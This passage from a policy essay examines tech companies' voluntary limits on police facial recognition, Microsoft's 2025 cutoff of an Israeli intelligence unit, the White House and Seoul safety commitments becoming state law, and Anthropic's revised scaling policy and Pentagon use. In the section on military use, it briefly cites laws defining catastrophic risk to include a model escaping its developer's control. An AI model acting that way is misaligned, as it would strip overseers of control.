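IBM's exception was the largest. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform whose final stage is face matching for law enforcement. Wilding noted in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the platform compares one photograph with many stored ones. In September 2020 IBM had called this the type of facial recognition "most likely to be used for mass surveillance". IBM answered that the platform was not general-purpose software and couldn't accept video, which is normally needed to scan a crowd. This defence is consistent with the wording of Krishna's letter, though probably not with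 what most readers thought it meant. By then IBM had apparently removed the post containing the letter from its website, as TechSpot found from web archives.

### Who kept supplying the police

US police had little trouble finding other suppliers because they already bought mostly from companies other than IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. In 2021 The Independent reported that most departments used lesser-known firms, including NEC of Japan, Idemia of France and Clearview AI, a New York start-up that lets police search billions of photographs collected from websites. In January 2020, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, an innocent man, after a false match by a system from DataWorks Plus, another lesser-known firm.

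When Smith announced Microsoft's refusal, he argued that if all the responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand", Black Americans may be no safer. Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police* quoted his conclusion: "We need Congress to act, not just tech companies alone."

### Laws before and after June 2020

Dates rule out the companies' refusals as a cause of the earliest laws.

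| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco bans use by city agencies, including the police |
| October 2019 | California bans facial recognition in police body cameras for three years |
| March 2020 | Washington State regulates government use |
| 8–11 June 2020 | Democrats in Congress introduce a police-reform bill; IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announce their refusals |
| 24 June 2020 | Boston's council votes for a ban |
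| September 2020 | Portland, Oregon, bans use by the city and by businesses open to the public |
| February 2021 | Minneapolis bans police use |
| July 2021 | Virginia's near-ban on use by local police takes effect |
| July 2022 | Virginia permits use under conditions |

Boston passed its ban only two weeks after the companies' announcements, but the ACLU's Massachusetts branch had been campaigning for bans since 2019, when neighbouring Somerville passed one. Portland's council had also begun its discussions in 2019. In Minneapolis, a city police officer had killed Floyd, which is a more obvious cause of the ban than anything a technology company did. The refusals may have helped councillors argue that even the vendors had doubts. But the city bans went further than the companies' limits and followed a model San Francisco had set in 2019.

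Microsoft did influence one facial recognition law, a Washington State statute, but by lobbying for it. The law's main sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked at Microsoft. Governor Jay Inslee signed it ten weeks before Microsoft's refusal, so the refusal played no part. The law requires agencies to publish a report on the technology before using it, to train staff and to have a person review important decisions. Police generally need a warrant for continuous surveillance or real-time identification, and vendors must let outsiders test their software for accuracy and bias. The ACLU's Washington branch opposed the law because it wanted a moratorium. In 2022, when Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition, it cited the law as an example of its advocacy.

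At the federal level, the companies joined an effort others had begun. Democrats introduced their police-reform bill on the day of IBM's letter, which already referred to it. The bill would have blocked real-time facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*. IBM lobbied for the bill, and in a later letter Padilla, the company's head of government affairs, urged Congress to pass it. The House passed it in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate never did.

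Refusing to sell until a law passed put little pressure on Congress. The strategy works best when people who want the product have to ask legislators for the law. Police who could buy from NEC or Clearview had no reason to ask, and those who disliked regulation were better off without a law. Microsoft had no police sales to resume, so it too lost little by waiting. It also kept the right to judge whether a future law was "grounded in human rights". Still, tying the refusal to a law may have made it last longer, because dropping it before Congress acts would embarrass Microsoft.

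The companies' clearest effect may have been on each other. Amazon acted two days after IBM, and Microsoft a day after Amazon. All three were responding to the same protests, but a company that stayed silent that week would have stood out.

### Limits and laws in 2026

The AWS terms of May 2026 retain Amazon's pause, and Microsoft still prohibits police from using its Azure service for facial recognition. A former employee's lawsuit alleged that Amazon had sold Rekognition's facial recognition to British police, which the company denied, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. In 2024 Microsoft also barred police worldwide from using its Azure OpenAI service for real-time facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras. It had earlier refused a California department's request for such a system, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft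 further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. IBM can claim to have kept to the letter of its promise, but since the Home Office contract it has again supplied face matching to police.

Police use of facial recognition has grown anyway. The FBI's 2025 inventory lists 50 uses of AI, up from 19 a year earlier, and facial recognition is among them. FedScoop reported that the bureau had not completed the required risk work for any high-impact use it had deployed. In April 2026 the ACLU counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that the ACLU also brought two lawsuits over such arrests that year, in Maryland and Florida.

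About fifteen states had some limit on police use of facial recognition by the end of 2024, but the rules differ widely. Some have lapsed, including California's ban on the technology in police body cameras, which expired in 2023. Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State* lists four state bills and two city bills still pending in New York. New Jersey legislators were at an earlier stage in November, when sponsors wanted to find out how police used the technology before choosing restrictions, according to Janoski (2026) in *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*.

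Five Democrats in Congress reintroduced a much stricter bill on 25 September 2026. Kimery (2026) wrote in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that the bill would bar federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit authorisation from Congress. Mills added that states would have to pass matching bans to receive certain federal grants. Earlier versions of the bill, the first from June 2020, did not become law.

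The European Union did pass a general law, the AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face scanning, in public places. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it beforehand. In urgent cases police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

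Looser rules with a later start date cover searches of recorded footage. The American refusals don't appear to have influenced the act, since the European Commission had already considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places in a leaked draft of January 2020. The act's prohibitions also apply whichever company supplies the software. One forbids building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, as Clearview did.

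## Microsoft and the Israeli military's surveillance data, 2025

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew services from a unit of the Israeli military, after journalists reported that the unit was storing millions of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company acted under its own terms of service, without an order from a court or regulator. The unit was already using the services, whereas Microsoft had no police customers when it promised in 2020 not to sell facial recognition to US police.

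### The calls on Azure

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage and computing platform. +972's article *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

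Unit 8200 had previously used its own servers to store the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to track everyone. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area of Azure. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of recorded calls. It isn't clear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy cloud services from Microsoft.

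Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several insisted it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army wants to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse".

Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data.

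### Two reviews

Microsoft had already investigated its Israeli military business after press reports and complaints from staff. It interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Neither limit explains why the review missed the calls, which were on Microsoft's own cloud.

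On 15 August, nine days after the new report, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with help from technical consultants. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees on 25 September that the company had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled specific subscriptions, including their cloud storage and AI services.

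Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, so it didn't need a new rule or the customer's consent to act. That prohibition covers civilians in any country, whereas Anthropic's later red line covered only domestic surveillance.

Microsoft did not have to prove what the files contained. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released in June 2026, the company gave ministry officials a chance to show that their use of the disabled services complied with the terms. In effect, Microsoft acted on strong indications and left the ministry, which knew what was in the files, to rebut them. Microsoft has not published any reply from the ministry.

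### What a supplier can see

The investigators read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers and consultants opened the ministry's files. Smith said the company does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation, because it has promised them privacy.

Business records can show how much storage a customer rents, in which country, and which AI services it pays for. They usually can't show whether the stored files are intercepted calls or old training videos. Microsoft needed someone who knew what the files were, and Smith thanked The Guardian, some of whose sources "had information we could not access".

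Microsoft has good reason to promise customers privacy, because a hospital or a bank would hesitate to rent storage from a company that opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But the promise means that Microsoft prohibits a use it has agreed not to look for, so enforcement depends heavily on leaks.

Some people at Microsoft may have known more than its headquarters did. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200 had said it was out of server space and that the files were audio, so "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were reservists, and the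 inquiry examined their conflicting loyalties. An employee with a security clearance from a foreign government may also know what the customer is doing but be forbidden to tell a manager abroad.

The faith-based group IPJC (2026) complained in a shareholder proposal that The Guardian had found the misuse and Microsoft's own human-rights checks had not. In its June summary, Microsoft had already promised to improve its reviews before signing national security contracts, look more closely at how it manages foreign clearances, review its policies periodically and give staff more guidance. It had also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These measures should help Microsoft learn more from its employees, but none lets it look inside a customer's account.

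Microsoft could also enforce its terms on Azure fairly easily, because it ran the servers, sent the bills and could switch the services off. A supplier whose model runs on a classified government network may not even have usage records. Some AI companies later tried to narrow this gap with technical safeguards in their Pentagon contracts.

### What Unit 8200 lost

The cutoff came seven weeks after the story, but the archive seemed to have left the Netherlands within days of publication, according to the Guardian follow-up excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the military answered questions about this, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance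 program, report says*, so the destination remains unconfirmed. Microsoft needed time to investigate before it could fairly cut anyone off, but investigating publicly also gives the customer warning and time to move its files elsewhere.

Israeli officials said the cutoff had done no damage. All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit’s cloud access* reported that the defence ministry had "acted through all required methods to ensure there would be no harm" and that the unit had backed up its data in advance. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that military operations had not been harmed. Officials would probably have said this even if the cutoff had done damage. The backup is also hard to reconcile with the military's denial in August that Microsoft had stored its data.

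The AI services may have been harder to replace than the storage. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) noted that Azure had also provided real-time processing and pattern-recognition models, and that the unit's analysis could become less efficient for a while. It cited analysts who thought the move was unlikely to paralyse intelligence gathering. The unit could also have at least partly gone back to its own machines. One source told +972 that buying servers would have been much cheaper than moving the data to Microsoft, though others said the military could not store so much data by itself.

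Microsoft kept most of its business with the ministry and continued to supply it with software, professional services, other Azure cloud and AI services, and help with cybersecurity. No Azure for Apartheid, a worker-led campaign against the contracts, welcomed the decision as "significant and unprecedented". But its spokesperson objected that Microsoft had disabled only "a small subset of services to only one unit", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) publicised a letter in which several rights groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. Organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the military in August 2026, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

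Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli military did shrink, however. Microsoft's headquarters later examined how other Israeli units used its products, and in May 2026 the head of its Israeli business, Alon Haimovich, left along with several managers. EFF took this as a sign that a company can be at least partly accountable to its own human-rights standards. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* cited estimates that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google in the preceding months. Microsoft and the defence ministry reportedly both wanted to renew their contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. The refusal does not fully explain this decline, because the Israeli government had been steering its agencies towards Amazon and Google since 2021.

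### Why Microsoft acted

Microsoft employees had protested its contracts with the Israeli military since at least 2024. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference. Microsoft dismissed two engineers for disrupting its fiftieth-anniversary celebration, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit citing surveillance misuse* reports that in August protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters and then occupied Smith's office, which led to arrests and more dismissals.

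The August protests can't have caused the second review, which Microsoft had announced before they began, but they may have made it harder for the company to end that review quietly. Earlier protests had helped bring about the first review, which cleared the company.

IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* concludes that outside journalism and the legal review triggered Microsoft's action, rather than internal criticism or whistle-blowing. This seems right about the open protests but too dismissive of whistle-blowers, since the journalists relied partly on Microsoft sources and leaked company documents. Employees who passed on information probably achieved more than those who interrupted speeches, although the protests may have encouraged some of the sources to talk.

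Microsoft also had legal reasons to act. The archive was in the European Union, where data protection law applies, and Ynet reported that the company feared lawsuits and regulatory fines there. Israel's justice ministry had also warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. After the story broke, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to act on the stored calls, as the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* records.

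In his memo, Smith cited only principle and the company's terms, and he may have been sincere. But a company that stored the same recordings in a country without such laws would have risked less by doing nothing, so the case is weaker evidence of what a refusal can achieve without a law.

### Whether any rule changed

Microsoft cut off some services to one customer and revised its own procedures. As of early December 2026, no Israeli rule on the surveillance of Palestinians appears to have changed as a result. The military maintained throughout that it complied with international law, and it reportedly responded by moving the data and continuing the programme.

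US rules on such cutoffs don't seem to have changed because of the case either. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), published in Lawfare, suggested that US lawmakers could consider whether the federal government should have a say when a technology company cuts off a security agency. Trump's June 2026 memorandum dealt with suppliers that disable a government's AI, but it protects US agencies and followed the dispute with Anthropic.

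Google and Amazon, the other large cloud providers, already served the Israeli government on terms that favoured it. They share Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud services contract from 2021. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) found that "adjusted" terms of service had replaced the companies' standard ones, and that the government could make "any use of any service" in their catalogues. Before Google won the contract, one of its lawyers had warned executives that Israel would be able to change the terms unilaterally. Google maintained that its ordinary terms and usage policy applied, but declined to discuss the adjusted terms, which Israel's finance ministry calls confidential.

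A month after Microsoft's decision, +972 published an investigation based on leaked documents, which The Wire republished as *No restrictions and a secret wink*. According to the investigation, the Nimbus contract forbids Google and Amazon from cutting Israel off, even if their policies change or Israel's use violates their terms. A company that did so would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. If the documents are accurate, neither company could do what Microsoft did without breaking its contract.

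Israel negotiated these protections years before the cutoff, and neither Google nor Amazon is known to have loosened or tightened them since. But the cutoff gave other governments a reason to want the same protections. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Microsoft's Kill Switch Over Israel's National Security* called for decisive action on the country's dependence on foreign technology companies. Berger expected security agencies to rely less on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if such cutoffs became common. Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* suggested that other companies might follow Microsoft's example, or that its rivals might take the business. Defence units have reportedly moved work to Amazon and Google since then, which fits the second possibility.

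## Voluntary safety commitments that became law, 2023–2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their most powerful models for severe risks and report on them publicly. Three years later California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring much the same. No refusal by Google, IBM, Amazon or Microsoft had led to a comparable statute. But those refusals were meant to limit what customers did with the companies' products, whereas the 2023 promises concerned the signatories' own conduct.

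### The White House commitments and who kept them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- attack their own models to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
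- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report publicly on what models can and cannot do
- research risks to society
- build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer

The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance and no penalty for breaking the commitments.

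*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The researchers looked for evidence in what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the scores. The whole team settled the rest.

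The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspected that the first group's normal business was closer to the promises. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which doesn't match its company scores.) They did best on marking AI-generated content, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got the points automatically.

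A company could score zero without breaking a promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A company with a high score might have tested its models anyway, so the score isn't evidence that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues also describe an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done. Six answered, and the magazine found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and public reporting.

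### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Some AI developers went further than the White House had asked by publishing safety frameworks describing how they would test for and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

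Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("frontier" means the most advanced models). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. Several signatories missed the Paris deadline.

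### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

California's legislature first tried to require much more than companies were already doing. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors and to be able to shut a model down completely. For a first offence that caused harm, the penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for a report instead.

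Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much narrower, and legislators narrowed it again before passing it. They removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

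The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) turns the central promise of Seoul, to publish a safety framework, into a legal duty:

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that chose to sign | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million |
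| What they must publish | A safety framework with risk thresholds and safeguards | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises its risk assessments |
| By when | The Paris summit of February 2025 | The model report by the day of release; a review of the framework every year |
| Incidents | No duty to report | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
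| Who checks | Nobody in particular; companies explain how outsiders are involved, if at all | The state attorney general, helped by protected whistleblowers |
| If risks are too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Whatever the company's own framework says |
| Changing the framework | No set procedure | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

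The law is stricter than the voluntary commitments in almost every row, but it does not require the one commitment that could have stopped a model, a promise to pause. Companies must comply with their own frameworks, so a promise to pause is enforceable while it remains in a company's framework, but the company may remove it if it publishes a reason.

Compliance with the law is also hard to verify. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to check it and would rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what a company says in public.

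Business groups had the opposite complaint. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error, and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also argued that a revenue threshold misses small developers of powerful models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. The objection to the threshold is fair, and the governor's own experts had raised it too. The objection to the fine is harder to take seriously, because the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold.

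### New York and Illinois copy the text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California's bill was final. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the amendment replaced much of the act with California's text. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

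New York kept some stricter terms. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will review the reports and can write further rules. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a statement with this office that identifies its owners and contacts.

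Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires the audits that California had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as substantially modelled on those of California and New York. Large developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027, and from January 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave the auditor access to unredacted documents, prohibited any financial interest between auditor and developer, and required the developer to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The law's maximum penalties match New York's, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety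 and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Developers sell the same models across the country, so three similar state laws affect them everywhere. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. That standard could still end, because a federal statute can override state laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

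### The European code of practice

The European Union moved from voluntary practice to law by a different route. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025 after consulting companies, academics and campaigners.

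Companies must comply with the act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. Signing and following the code gives a company a simpler way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance by other means. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which requires a safety framework, a report on each covered model and prompt notice of serious incidents, all sent to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that maximum is far more than an American state can impose for one violation.

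GovAI claims too much when it counts the AI Act itself among the laws founded on company frameworks. The Commission proposed the act in 2021, and the European Parliament had voted for rules on general-purpose models before Anthropic published its policy. The claim is much more plausible for the code, which calls for the kind of document that companies were already writing.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

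On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known company framework. The new version removed an earlier commitment "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, the company said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose influence (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In a separate statement, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost,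 *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

Critics replied that a promise was never worth much if it lapsed when competitors pressed ahead. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety promises worthless. He also relayed the concern that other companies might ask why they should make this commitment if Anthropic can't.

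Anthropic's argument about pausing unilaterally is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when the company already had strong competitors and made the promise anyway. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added duties, providing for a published safety roadmap, regular risk reports and external review. These give outsiders more information about what the company is doing but don't commit it to stopping. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

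Anthropic made the change less than two months after SB 53 took effect. In its letter supporting the bill, the company had warned that without such a law, laboratories could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law did not prevent Anthropic from dialling back its main promise, because it regulates how a company changes its framework but lets the company decide what the framework contains.

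OpenAI had already made a similar exception in April 2025, two months after Google deleted its exclusions for weapons and surveillance. It said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each such condition is understandable on its own, but if every company's safeguards depend on its competitors' safeguards, one careless developer can give them all grounds to relax theirs.

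### Why this practice became law

Legislators said they were building on what companies already did. In its law, California's legislature found that the major developers had "voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some did not report enough. New York's law repeats the finding almost word for word. Both laws officially acknowledge the companies' practices and borrow from them, which is better evidence of influence than exists for any of the earlier refusals.

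The two California bills come close to a test of whether companies' existing practices affect a bill's chances of becoming law. They had the same sponsor and went to the same governor a year apart. SB 1047 required things that companies were not doing and failed, while SB 53 mostly required things that the leading companies already did and became law. The comparison isn't perfect, since the experts' report had made it politically easier for Newsom to sign the second bill. He had also objected to SB 1047 for other reasons, including that it covered only the largest models.

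Compliance required little new work from the companies most able to fight the bill. The system cards they already published, which describe a model's abilities and test results, could satisfy the duty to report on new models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's letter, in which the company wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. The company also welcomed "a level playing field". A company that already pays for a practice gains when the law makes its competitors pay for it too, so Anthropic's support served its interests as well as its principles.

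Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois used it as one. A legislator who starts from an existing law can focus political effort on one addition, as Illinois did with audits. Annual independent audits were not standard practice in the industry, so the Illinois addition suggests that laws based on voluntary practice can later require more than that practice.

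Refusals aimed at the military or the police had few of these advantages. Fewer companies had adopted the same limit, and those that kept it could lose a customer. A law making such a limit permanent would also have had to bind the government, whose agencies often wanted the disputed use. By contrast, no state agency in California or New York stood to lose anything when Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety tests.

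### What the laws leave out about military use

None of the three state laws prohibits any military or intelligence use of AI. All of them define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Mass surveillance doesn't meet this definition, however many people it covers, because it doesn't have to injure anyone or destroy any property.

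Autonomous weapons come closer to fitting the definitions of catastrophic risk, because one item on the list is conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder if a human had done it. But all three definitions exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government", an exception that California's legislators added while narrowing SB 53. The exclusion works much like an "any lawful use" term in a contract. If no other law forbids a federal use, these laws don't treat its dangers as catastrophic risk.

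California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. The Pentagon could therefore, in principle, negotiate a term that relieves a supplier of a duty under the state's law. New York's act has no such clause. All three laws let companies redact published documents to protect national security.

These laws also do little to protect a company's red lines. SB 53 requires developers to publish any "generally applicable restrictions" on the use of a new model, which would normally include a public ban on surveillance. A special exception for one agency is not generally applicable, so the company need not disclose it under this rule. A company can also abandon a red line on weapons or surveillance without breaking the law, unless it had written that limit into its safety framework.

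The European AI Act excludes AI systems that are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to civilians must still meet the act's duties for that model, but those duties don't limit what an army does with it. In the United States, Congress took up military AI in separate bills.

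## Anthropic's two restrictions and the Pentagon's response, 2025–2026

No state AI law limits what the military does with a model, so Anthropic's restrictions on military use rested on its contracts alone. The Pentagon worked under those restrictions for about a year before asking Anthropic to drop them. The company gave up most of them but kept two, and within eight months the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's models.

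### Claude's route into classified systems

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that can analyse Top Secret documents. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for these customers. By January 2026 the policy let the Pentagon use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The policy had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

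The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. One of its agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 Claude received the government's highest level of cloud security approval for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches of government. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the court's order, found nothing in the Pentagon's records from before 2 March 2026 that identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

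Anthropic could not technically enforce the two restrictions. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once a contractor has installed it on a classified network. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Microsoft, by contrast, had been able to switch off services it provided to the Israeli military. If a Pentagon analyst had used Claude to profile Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. The restrictions could still have constrained officials who keep to their contracts, and Pentagon lawyers check contracts carefully.

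### The instruction of 9 January

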